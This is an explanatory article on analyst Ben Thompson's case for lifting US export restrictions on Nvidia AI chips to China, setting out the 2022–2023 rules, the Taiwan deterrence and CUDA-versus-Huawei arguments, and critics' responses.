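# Ben Thompson's case for letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China

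## Ben Thompson, Nvidia's chips and the US export rules

Ben Thompson is an American business analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the strategy of technology companies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, above all those of the American company Nvidia. Thompson calls these restrictions the chip ban. He also uses the term for the rules that stop Chinese companies from having such chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia relies on. In February 2025 he proposed ending the ban while tightening separate US controls on chipmaking machines.

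### Thompson and his readers

Thompson has written Stratechery since 2013, full-time since 2014. His earlier employers include Microsoft and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. His weekly articles are free to read. Subscribers get three more updates a week, and their payments make up the vast majority of his income. For several of his posts on chips, only a summary of a sentence or two is public. His *About* page states that he owns no individual shares in companies he writes about, does no consulting, and takes no speaking fees from companies he covers. These disclosures matter because Nvidia stood to gain a great deal from what he recommended. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, also pressed Washington to allow sales to China, but he made his own arguments.

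Thompson's readers include policymakers. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, from January 2026, he agreed that Stratechery is widely read in Washington and said that people call to ask his opinion and sometimes yell at him. He also said that he writes about Chinese companies only occasionally because the Chinese market is hard to understand from outside. His expertise is in how technology businesses compete, and his case for selling chips to China relies more on that than on special knowledge of the Chinese military or leadership.

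Thompson had lived in Taipei "off and on for over two decades" when he made his proposal in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025. He gave his time in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory, as one reason for approaching the subject cautiously. He moved back to the United States the same year.

### Who makes what

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. This suits both training (building an AI model) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests). A big model needs many chips working together, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data from the others, so the links between chips also matter. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's contents from memory again for each piece.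 Memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between a chip and its memory) therefore often limits inference more than the chip's calculation speed does.

Nvidia designs these chips but owns no factory. TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, where it keeps its research and its most advanced plants. TSMC also makes Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta's own AI chips, so nearly the whole American AI industry depends on one company in Taiwan. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes it hard for customers to leave Nvidia. Programmers have built their AI software on CUDA for years, and it runs only on Nvidia chips, so moving to another supplier means redoing much of that work.

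China has a parallel chain. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips and offers its own programming platform, CANN, in place of CUDA. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, makes Ascend chips on a 7-nanometre (7nm) process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same space. By Thompson's figures, TSMC fitted about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre at 7nm, 138 million at 5nm and 216 million on the better version of its 3nm process.

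SMIC is limited by the machines it uses to print circuits. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government, at Washington's urging, does not let it sell them to China. A manufacturer can print finer lines with DUV by exposing the same layer of a chip two or four times with slightly different patterns, but this takes more machine time and ruins more chips. SMIC reached 7nm that way, and Thompson thinks it's reasonable to assume that the company will get no further until a Chinese supplier builds an EUV machine.

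SMIC did not make every Ascend chip, though, so counting them is a poor way to measure what SMIC can do by itself. According to Rhodium Group's July 2025 research note *Back to the Future*, Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms as fronts to buy Ascend processors from TSMC. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts the number of these processors at more than two million.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

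The first of the two big rules was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. Officials used two measurements to decide which chips counted as advanced, and a seller needed a licence only if its chip reached the limit on both.

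One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its best chip at the time, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. (Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion because it counts a shortcut that skips zeros. The rule uses the figure without the shortcut, which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists.) The other measurement was the speed of the chip's links to other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

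Nvidia needed to get under only one of the two limits, and it chose the one on link speed. It made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, and made the A800 by slowing the links on the older A100. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the processors themselves lost no performance. The slower links made training slower and more expensive, but DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, later trained well-known models largely on H800s.

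On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap. The announcement by its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped link speed from the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and had a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Explaining the density test in 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that officials seem to have feared that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but that a limit of 1,600 alone would have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips that nobody meant to restrict. Sellers had to notify the department about chips in a band between the unrestricted and restricted ones. The department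 also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Renting time on restricted chips in someone else's data centre stayed legal.

The H800 has the same processor as the H100, so it failed the new test. Nvidia then produced the H20, cutting the processor's performance sharply because that was what officials now measured. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* described the H20 as right on the line for both performance and density. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. The H20 is poor for training large models but good for inference.

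In the table below, the H20 and H200 scores and the H20's memory figure come from a chart in the bank MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The H800's link speed comes from Thompson. The other memory and link figures are Nvidia's own, for the versions with the fastest links.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China at launch |
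|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred |
| H800 | as H100 | as H100 | 400 | Allowed, until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | No limit under the 2023 rule | Allowed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | Barred |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and it is not a version made for China. How far it exceeds the export rules depends on which limit is used. The Institute for Progress gives a figure of almost ten times the limit and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives nine, which fits the lower limit of 1,600. The H200 has a little over three times the processing power allowed under the 4,800 limit, and more than six times that of the H20, the chip China could buy. The US government later changed its policy on both chips, barring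 and then readmitting the H20 in 2025 and approving the H200 that December.

### How Thompson came to oppose the ban

Thompson was worried about Taiwan before the rules existed. In May 2020, when the first Trump administration was cutting Huawei off from TSMC, he wrote that TSMC helped deter a war, because China and the United States both needed its chips and fighting would probably wreck its factories. Cutting China off would weaken that deterrent. He also raised his concern about CUDA early, in a 2022 post that, according to its summary on Stratechery's *Chips* page, explained why barring Nvidia from China was bad for the company's "CUDA moat".

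But Thompson did not come out against the October 2022 rule. In Stratechery's *Chips and China*, published three weeks after it, his answer to whether the ban was the right move depended on the time horizon. Over the medium term he expected it to hurt China significantly in AI, as intended. Over the long term he thought the United States might have thrown away a permanent advantage. Building rivals to TSMC and ASML is so slow and expensive, he argued, that China would have kept buying from them if not for politics, and the ban gave it a reason to build its own. In the short term he was more worried about Taiwan than before, but still doubted that war would come because the American and Chinese economies had so much to lose. When Nvidia brought out the A800 to get round the rule, he called this unsurprising.

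Thompson's view was next tested on 29 August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) described the buzz that followed in both countries. The analysis firm TechInsights took one of the phones apart and confirmed that SMIC had made its 7nm processor, as Dick James reported in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. Many in Washington took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. Thompson thought they were overreacting, and later called the response "overwrought", as quoted in ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. TSMC had already shown that DUV machines could make 7nm chips, China owned plenty of them, and SMIC had made a simpler 7nm chip in 2022. He also thought that SMIC was almost certainly making the phone's chip at an uneconomic cost.

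He set out that reasoning again in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, published on 18 October 2023, the day after the second rule. He was not always against the ban, and most of the article is about how it could succeed. Officials had tried to hold China at chips of about 10nm, which he argued made no sense because the same machines could make 7nm. He thought the control on EUV machines was the one that would really limit China, because chips required EUV from 5nm onward. TSMC's costs supported his argument. The cost of a billion transistors rose from about $1.45 at 7nm to $1.74 at 5nm, when the expensive EUV machines came in, but fell to $1.31 on the better 3nm process. If that continued, a country without EUV would fall further behind every few years in price as well as speed.

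He also called the H800 a real loophole. TSMC made that chip with EUV, and he thought AI was the military use of chips that should concern the United States most. He expected the ban's benefit to show in "the capabilities of 2030 and beyond". He granted that there were still good arguments against the ban, but he treated the decision as one made long ago.

Thompson's writing over the next fifteen months shows no abrupt change in his position. He kept interviewing Gregory Allen, who analyzes export controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and the summary of their December 2024 conversation includes the idea that the United States had to accept that it had "already declared silicon war". In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited AI exports to many countries besides China. According to the summary on his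 *SMIC* page, Thompson wrote on 14 January that "the motivation makes sense" but that the precedent and the second-order effects were worrisome.

Six weeks later he proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, though he conceded in the summary of his follow-up that week that ending the ban "might be a mistake". He had changed his mind about selling the chips themselves. In 2023 he had considered the H800 a gap in the export controls, but by February 2025 he wanted to let Nvidia sell China something better. His view of chipmaking equipment had hardly changed since 2023, and his fears for Taiwan and CUDA were older still.

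His case now rests on three premises. On Taiwan, he thinks China has a powerful reason to leave the island alone as long as Chinese companies need TSMC's chips. On Huawei, he thinks the ban is forcing China to build an alternative to CUDA, and that selling China Nvidia's best chips is the surest way to hold that alternative back. On computing power, he accepts that sales would "unleash" Chinese AI but doubts that the United States can cut China off from AI in any case.

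## Would Chinese dependence on Taiwan's chip factories deter war?

Thompson set out his argument about Taiwan in Stratechery on 25 February 2025, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. It has four steps:

1. The American AI industry depends completely on TSMC, and therefore on Taiwan.
2. China needed TSMC too, and this was one of its reasons for leaving Taiwan alone.
3. The chip ban reduces China's need for TSMC but not America's.
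4. If Chinese companies depended on TSMC again, an attack on Taiwan would cost China more, so China would be less likely to attack.

The evidence for American dependence is strong. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but they have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Thompson noted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a Chinese invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. It recommends making more AI chips at home.

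Thompson thought that chips had helped keep the peace, along with military strength, trade and each side's war-fighting credibility. He thought that much of this had shifted in China's favour. China's armed forces had overtaken Taiwan's, its partnership with Russia let it import oil and food by land, and the United States had lost much of its manufacturing.

Thompson also argued that China has held off from war partly because its position improves every year, which makes waiting sensible. If the United States were developing AI with military uses while China could not, waiting would start to favour the Americans, and China would have reason to act sooner. He repeated this argument in January 2026 in answer to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson said that AI, unlike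 nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which it accused of breaking a settlement over sanctions violations. Thompson predicted that week that the ban would spur China to make the high-precision components it had been content to buy abroad, and he quoted that passage in the 2025 article.

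The following year the Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei. In Stratechery's *China, Leverage, and Values*, Thompson argued that China had lacked motivation to replace American hardware because the United States had kept selling it. But he wasn't calling for sales to continue. He thought American leverage was at its peak, and that China had started the technology conflict years earlier by shutting out American internet services.

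Taiwan became central to Thompson's argument in 2020, when the administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and he warned about deterrence. The 2025 article also quotes that warning. Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics*, from May 2020, considered the danger to the United States. TSMC's factories were within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and in the long run China might have its own chip supplier while still threatening America's. Thompson therefore supported TSMC's plan for a factory in Arizona.

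In October 2022, Thompson asked in Stratechery what use TSMC would be to China if China could no longer buy the company's best chips. He was also worried about the older, simpler chips used in cars and appliances. For advanced chips, the United States could fall back on Intel, which was three to five years behind TSMC. But in 2019 American factories had only 9% of the market for chips above 45 nanometres and 6% of the market for those between 28 and 45. As China built its own factories for these older chips, it would have more to gain from destroying TSMC, because the United States would lose its supply of basic chips as well as advanced ones.

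Thompson was right that restrictions would make China try harder to build its own chips, but that doesn't show that buying from TSMC had been deterring China from going to war.

### The proposal

Thompson's first recommendation was to let Chinese companies, including Huawei, manufacture at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. Washington could offer this as part of a broader agreement with Beijing. Thompson expected Huawei to choose TSMC once it had the option, because TSMC's chips were better than SMIC's and the gap would grow. He expected this even though Huawei's founder may have told Xi Jinping, China's leader, that the company could do without outside manufacturers. Huawei would still order from SMIC, but it would order less and with less urgency. TSMC's help would also make Huawei a stronger rival to Nvidia, so Thompson wanted to let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy Nvidia's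 best chips, which would give them less reason to leave CUDA.

He also wanted much stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC's 7nm process depends almost completely on Western machines, and he thought the existing controls had mostly failed because of generous loopholes, which he blamed on China's importance as a customer for American equipment makers. In 2022 he had seen good reasons to keep selling China machines for older chips: American consumers needed those chips, and most equipment makers earned about a third of their revenue in China. By 2025 he was willing to let the companies lose that revenue.

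The rest of the plan was for the United States to stop depending on Taiwan. It would subsidise factories for older chips, because no company has a commercial reason to build them while TSMC exists. These factories would also buy some of the machines that China could no longer buy.

Intel would become a manufacturer for other companies. Broadcom or Qualcomm would take over Intel's processor business for a nominal price and guarantee orders for its factories. The government would then subsidise Nvidia chips made by Intel. If Nvidia declined, as Thompson expected, the government would place a huge order for Intel's own AI chips and let companies use them free if they made their work open source. It would also subsidise start-ups that manufactured at Intel, and would protect models built on American-made chips from copyright claims if their developers released the training data. Stratechery's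 *Intel and the Least Bad Option*, published in August 2025, supported the US government's decision to take a stake in Intel.

Thompson's recommendations to sell China chips and restrict its access to chipmaking equipment depend on each other. If China could buy both Nvidia's chips and the machines to make its own, it could use Nvidia's while SMIC caught up, and its dependence on TSMC would be temporary. If it could buy neither, it would have a strong reason to build its own industry and little to lose if TSMC were destroyed. Under Thompson's proposal, China could easily buy chips made by TSMC but would struggle to replace them. He accepted that tighter equipment controls might push China to develop rival machines, but he cared more about making Taiwan important to China.

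Thompson himself wrote that the proposal included ideas he found "distasteful, against my principles, and even downright dangerous" when taken separately. In a follow-up, *More Chip Curbs?*, he conceded that ending the ban might be a mistake and hoped that people who wanted more restrictions would see that they could be wrong too, according to Stratechery's summary.

In March 2026, Thompson told TBPN, a technology talk show, that the United States should sell China chips "a generation or two behind". A year earlier, he had wanted to sell it the best ones. He still wanted Chinese companies to be able to manufacture at TSMC. That would make the limit on Nvidia's chips matter less, because Huawei could have its own designs made on TSMC's newest process.

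### How much chips matter to Beijing

In 2000, the journalist Craig Addison described a "silicon shield", the idea that chips protect Taiwan. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised the phrase in 2021. In Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real*, an analyst named Hsu argues that the theory was more accurate in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build its technology sector and TSMC was eager to expand in China.

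Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, responded to Thompson directly in an August 2025 episode titled *EMERGENCY POD*. He guessed that AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding whether to go to war, behind politics in Beijing and Taipei, the reliability of the Chinese army, and the willingness of the United States and Japan to fight. He thought technology analysts gave chips too much weight because chips were what they knew.

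Thompson had complained that many people in the debate treated the United States as the only country making choices. Schneider said Thompson was making the same mistake. Chinese companies have often advanced under difficult conditions, Schneider argued, so it was strange to assume that a China short of AI chips would start a war instead of trying to make better chips.

Schneider and Heim both accepted that dependence on TSMC might matter "on the margin". Even a small reduction in the risk of war would be important, because *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at 10% or more. But nobody in the debate has a good way to measure the reduction. China also didn't invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and for part of that time Taiwan had the stronger military, so we can't infer from the long peace how much chips contributed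 to it.

Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, calls the silicon shield a weak deterrent because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it would otherwise lose the chance of unification. It also doubts that China would invade to capture TSMC, since the factories couldn't run without supplies from the United States and its allies. That is a good answer to people who fear a seizure, but it doesn't address Thompson's worry that China would destroy the factories, which it could do without being able to run them.

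Research on trade partly supports Thompson. A study described in War on the Rocks found that trade ties still deter armed conflict, although in a different way now that production is global. The study argues that the usual account of the silicon shield gets the mechanism wrong, and that American thinking about deterrence should start from ASML, because even TSMC can't operate without its machines.

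### Would China attack sooner without AI?

Thompson's second argument applies only if the United States gets decisive military AI and China doesn't. That was not the situation in February 2025, when he considered DeepSeek's models worthy competitors to American GPT-4-class models. He is warning about what would happen if the export controls worked extremely well.

Schneider thought that even then, an American lead might make war less likely. If AI made American and Taiwanese forces much stronger, a Chinese leader might conclude that an attack had no chance of success. Which of them is right probably depends on timing. Thompson is describing the period before the United States has the lead, when China has a reason to strike first if it sees the lead coming, while Schneider is describing the period after, when the lead could deter China.

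Thompson's case also has a tension, because China would go to war over AI only if AI were very important militarily, and the more important it is, the more dangerous it is to help China get it. He recognised this in the TBPN interview, saying that giving China powerful AI was not a good thing "in a vacuum" but that he thought it safer if China also depended on Taiwan than if only the United States did. He also said that his years in Taiwan made him biased.

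### Would China depend on TSMC again?

China never stopped depending on TSMC. Heim pointed out that nearly all Chinese companies could still have chips made there, as long as they weren't AI chips. According to Miller, AI chips are a small portion of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China, and most of the rest are for smartphones and PCs. Thompson is right that the ban reduced China's dependence, particularly for Huawei, but if buying chips from TSMC restrains China, most of that restraint remained in 2025. Ending the ban would therefore add less restraint than his article suggests.

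Thompson could reply that AI chips matter more than their share of sales, because AI may decide which country is stronger. Miller saw little sign that Xi thinks so. SMIC was still using much of its limited 7nm production for smartphones, which would be odd if China believed it was in a race for decisive AI.

If a war destroyed TSMC, China could also keep using the Nvidia chips it had already bought and would lose only new ones. The loss would hurt more over time because, as Heim said, new chips improve so quickly that a model like the H20 stops mattering within five or six years. A Chinese government planning an attack could stockpile chips first.

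Beijing also might not allow the dependence to grow. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), an academic study of Taiwan's chip industry, draws on research into "weaponised interdependence", in which a country pressures others through its control of something they need. Those under pressure may then look for new suppliers. The United States had already put this kind of pressure on ZTE and Huawei, and Thompson wanted it to put more on SMIC while inviting Chinese companies back to TSMC. Chinese leaders could reasonably see the invitation as temporary.

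Beijing's reaction to the H20 in 2025 suggests that it was suspicious. Within weeks of Washington's decision to allow sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the chips contained a remote "kill switch". Miller thought the fear might be genuine, but that Beijing might also be trying to steer buyers towards Huawei or win concessions from Nvidia. Heim expected the large Chinese technology companies to buy both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, because they couldn't know when Washington would change its policy again.

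Thompson's plan depends on Chinese companies wanting better chips than SMIC can make, not on Beijing trusting the United States. Controls on chipmaking equipment are supposed to keep SMIC behind. Heim opposed selling the H20 but agreed with the equipment controls. He said he would object far more strongly to selling China EUV machines than to selling it AI chips.

How long SMIC will stay behind is uncertain. Thompson's assumption that it would stay near 7nm depended on China having no EUV machine of its own. In December 2025 Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast on China, cited a Reuters report that China had "cracked" ASML's EUV technology (Kuo (2025), in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). Even if the report is right, China would still have to learn to make chips on such a machine cheaply and in large numbers.

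### Who would get fewer chips?

TSMC can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers saw its output as the main bottleneck for new AI data centres. TSMC spent $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. But a new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei didn't expect a significant increase in capacity until 2028 or 2029.

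Until then, chips made for China will mostly displace chips for other customers, unless TSMC makes them on production lines with spare capacity. For a rough sense of scale, Heim estimated in August 2025 that the United States was producing about ten million AI chips that year, and he cited projections that Nvidia might sell China a million H20s. Huawei's orders would add to that demand, and Huawei would want the most advanced processes, as TSMC's American customers do.

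In February 2025 Thompson presented Huawei's orders as a benefit to TSMC, which would lose some business to subsidised American factories. A year later TSMC had more orders than it could fill. In *TSMC Risk* he restated his China policy and then described the chip shortage at length without discussing how the policy would affect it. He urged the big American technology companies to help turn Intel or Samsung into a real alternative to TSMC. He thought revenue lost to the shortage was more likely to persuade them than fear of a war over Taiwan.

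## Do Nvidia sales in China hold Huawei back?

Thompson's second premise is that the chip ban was forcing China to develop an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. In February 2025 he wrote in Stratechery that Nvidia strongly opposed the ban for this reason, as well as for the lost revenue. He thought American interests were better served with "Nvidia in control, not Huawei", and that the best way to ensure this was to let companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek buy Nvidia's best chips.

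The argument is roughly that a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips turns to Huawei's Ascend. Its engineers then have to get their models running on CANN, Huawei's programming platform, which means finding the faults and writing whatever is missing. Huawei gets the revenue and the fixes, so the next company finds Ascend easier to use. Once enough companies have done this, Chinese programmers no longer need CUDA, and Nvidia can't easily win them back even if Washington lifts the ban.

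Thompson contrasted Huawei with AMD, Nvidia's American rival. In his view, AMD makes great chips with poor software, and the leading AI labs have neither the time nor the expertise to fix it. They can also buy from Nvidia instead. He thought Chinese companies had both the skill and the motivation to improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and he expected Ascend to become a serious contender, particularly for inference.

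Thompson and Huang agreed on much of this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (May 2025). Thompson said it was "precisely backwards" to limit chip sales while letting China buy chipmaking machines, partly because chips are harder to track. When Huang described what Nvidia was losing in China, Thompson called it "the real threat to CUDA in the long run".

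In that conversation, only Huang argued that a Chinese alternative would then spread abroad. He said a computing platform with more users attracts more developers, whose applications bring in still more users. He also said half the world's AI developers were in China, so he expected a platform that won there to spread around the world. This claim matters a great deal for American interests, and Huang's company had a lot to gain from selling in China, a market he put at about $50 billion a year.

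### The H20 dispute

The Trump administration restricted H20 sales to China in a letter to Nvidia on 9 April 2025. Rhodium Group noted that the administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day. Huang told Thompson the next month that Nvidia had written off about $5.5 billion of inventory and given up $15 billion of sales.

According to the summary of Thompson's April post, Nvidia would apparently never get to sell AI chips to China again, "even crappy ones". This proved wrong within three months. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20.

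Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a reason much like Thompson's when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". But he also suggested that H20 sales were a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, although Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Officials also said, for the first time, that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along, so Chinese buyers had good reason to wonder how long the supply would last.

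In August Trump added a fee. He said, in remarks ChinaTalk reproduced, that he asked Nvidia for 20% and settled for 15%. He also called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei had a similar chip. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, disagreed. The H20 moves four terabytes a second to and from its memory, while Huawei's Ascend 910C moves 3.2. The 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and complex kind that American rules stopped China from buying in December 2024.

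By then, according to the research firm Capital Economics, Chinese leaders were "actively discouraging purchases of the H20" after years of scrambling for advanced chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia soon asked its manufacturer Foxconn to suspend H20 production (cited in Domino Theory, 2025).

### Beijing and its companies

Bill Bishop, who co-hosts a podcast about China in Thompson's subscription bundle, thought that selling the H20 was naive. In an August 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), he said Xi had explicitly ordered technology companies to build a Chinese alternative and stop depending on Nvidia. Chinese AI labs were under pressure to use Ascend even though it would slow them down in the near term. If Bishop is right, American sales can't keep China dependent for long, because the Chinese government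 has already decided against it.

Rhodium Group made a similar argument from an earlier example. In 2024, before Washington restricted the H20, China's planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the chip. Rhodium thought the rules were a sign that Beijing meant to tilt the market towards Huawei, even if it didn't enforce them.

Rhodium also saw a problem with the sliding scale, the policy of letting China buy better American chips as its own improve. Under that policy, each advance by Huawei would also give Chinese companies access to a better Nvidia chip, so Beijing would have more reason to support Huawei. Thompson's later position may have the same problem, since in 2026 he favoured selling chips a generation or two behind the best.

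Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, took the other side in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* in November 2026. He accepted that Beijing wants self-sufficiency and discourages companies from buying Nvidia, and cited the $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024. But he argued that Chinese companies had been willing customers, and that cutting them off will only help the government reach that goal.

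Mueller's distinction between the government and the companies is probably the best answer to Bishop. Beijing wants everyone to use Ascend, but a company competing with ByteDance wants whichever chip works best. As long as companies can buy Nvidia's chips, the government has to persuade them not to, and an American ban makes that unnecessary. Still, the ban can't have started China's effort to make its own chips, so the disagreement is about how much it adds to that effort. Thompson himself wrote in 2018, long before the ban on AI chips, that China was "already investing heavily in chips".

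Heim thought Nvidia's sales would take little business from Huawei, because the big Chinese companies would keep buying Huawei's Ascend chips as a hedge while Huawei improved. In that case, Nvidia's chips would help China through the years when Huawei's weren't good enough, and China would switch to Huawei anyway.

In December 2025, Washington agreed to license sales of the H200 to China, a decision Thompson supported as "a return to longstanding U.S. policy". Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate among Chinese official media and policy commentators over whether to buy the chip and speed up Chinese AI or refuse it and protect the country's long-term autonomy. One commentator, Wu Zihao, expected little immediate harm to Chinese chips but warned that dependence on Nvidia "may prove impossible to reverse", which is the outcome Thompson hoped for. ChinaTalk's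 *H200s Sale* called Wu's view somewhat representative.

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that supports technology companies' access to foreign markets, saw strong demand for the H200 among Chinese companies and wanted American negotiators to press Beijing to let the companies buy it. For months there was little sign of deliveries. US officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The label doesn't show whether Beijing, Washington or the companies caused the delay.

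Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). At that rate it would have sold nearly $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the market Huang had described. But Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips by the time it reported those sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's discouragement clearly didn't end demand, but Nvidia was far from controlling the market, and one quarter is too short to show whether the sales hurt Huawei.

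### How many chips can Huawei make?

Thompson's April 2025 post also discussed the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei supercomputer that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The Monexus (2026), a news site, reports that it delivers about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), against 180 for Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 chips. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, puts its performance at double that of Nvidia's system.

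Huawei's chips average about 0.8 petaflops each, a little under a third of the 2.5 for Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by using more than five times as many chips.

Thompson wrote that the machine took up dramatically more space and power than the NVL72, and that nobody with a choice would pick it. But export controls had left China without that choice, he argued, and China could build power stations much faster than the United States. He quoted this passage again in *AI on the Ballot* (2026), after American voters had backed a wave of local measures against data centres. He added that once China works out how to make leading-edge chips, its electricity might be "an insurmountable advantage".

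Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, wasn't surprised by the CloudMatrix either. In ChinaTalk's 2025 *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said government analysts had always assumed Huawei could link its chips together without losing performance. He thinks Huawei's main constraint is how many chips it can make.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 vary widely. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Rhodium Group reported that others projected 700,000 or more, counting those with processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. McGuire calculated 300,000 from a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to double production to 600,000 in 2026. He thought even that many wouldn't fill Colossus 2, Elon Musk's largest data centre. Memory may limit production even more than processors do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel,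 Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck.

If each Ascend does a third as much as an Nvidia chip, 200,000 of them do the work of roughly 60,000 Nvidia chips, and 700,000 do the work of about 220,000. Huang had said Nvidia would make five million chips that year. Not all of those were its best chips, but the gap is still very large.

McGuire expected the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to grow. He said Huawei's published plans included no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, and by then Nvidia's best would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match the seven or eight million chips he expected Nvidia to make in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million. Even if 30% of its processors worked and three quarters of those survived packaging, that would take 11 million wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut chips from. TSMC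 makes about 17 million wafers a year in total.

These numbers are a serious problem for Thompson's premise. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia into China gives the country more chips without reducing Huawei's sales in the short run. Heim pointed out that a million H20s would be five times the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's output. McGuire's figures also count against Huang's fear that Huawei will take over foreign markets, because Huawei would have to satisfy Chinese demand first.

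Thompson could answer that the shortage will end, and that Huawei will then be more dangerous if Chinese programmers have already left CUDA. That's reasonable, but it means that the two halves of his plan, selling Nvidia chips and restricting chipmaking equipment, partly serve the same purpose. The better the equipment controls work, the longer Huawei stays short of chips and the less the United States needs Nvidia's sales to hold it back, so those sales matter most if the controls fail.

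McGuire also worried that if Washington lets American companies sell China only chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, those companies will gain by exaggerating how good Huawei is. He thought Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" was an example.

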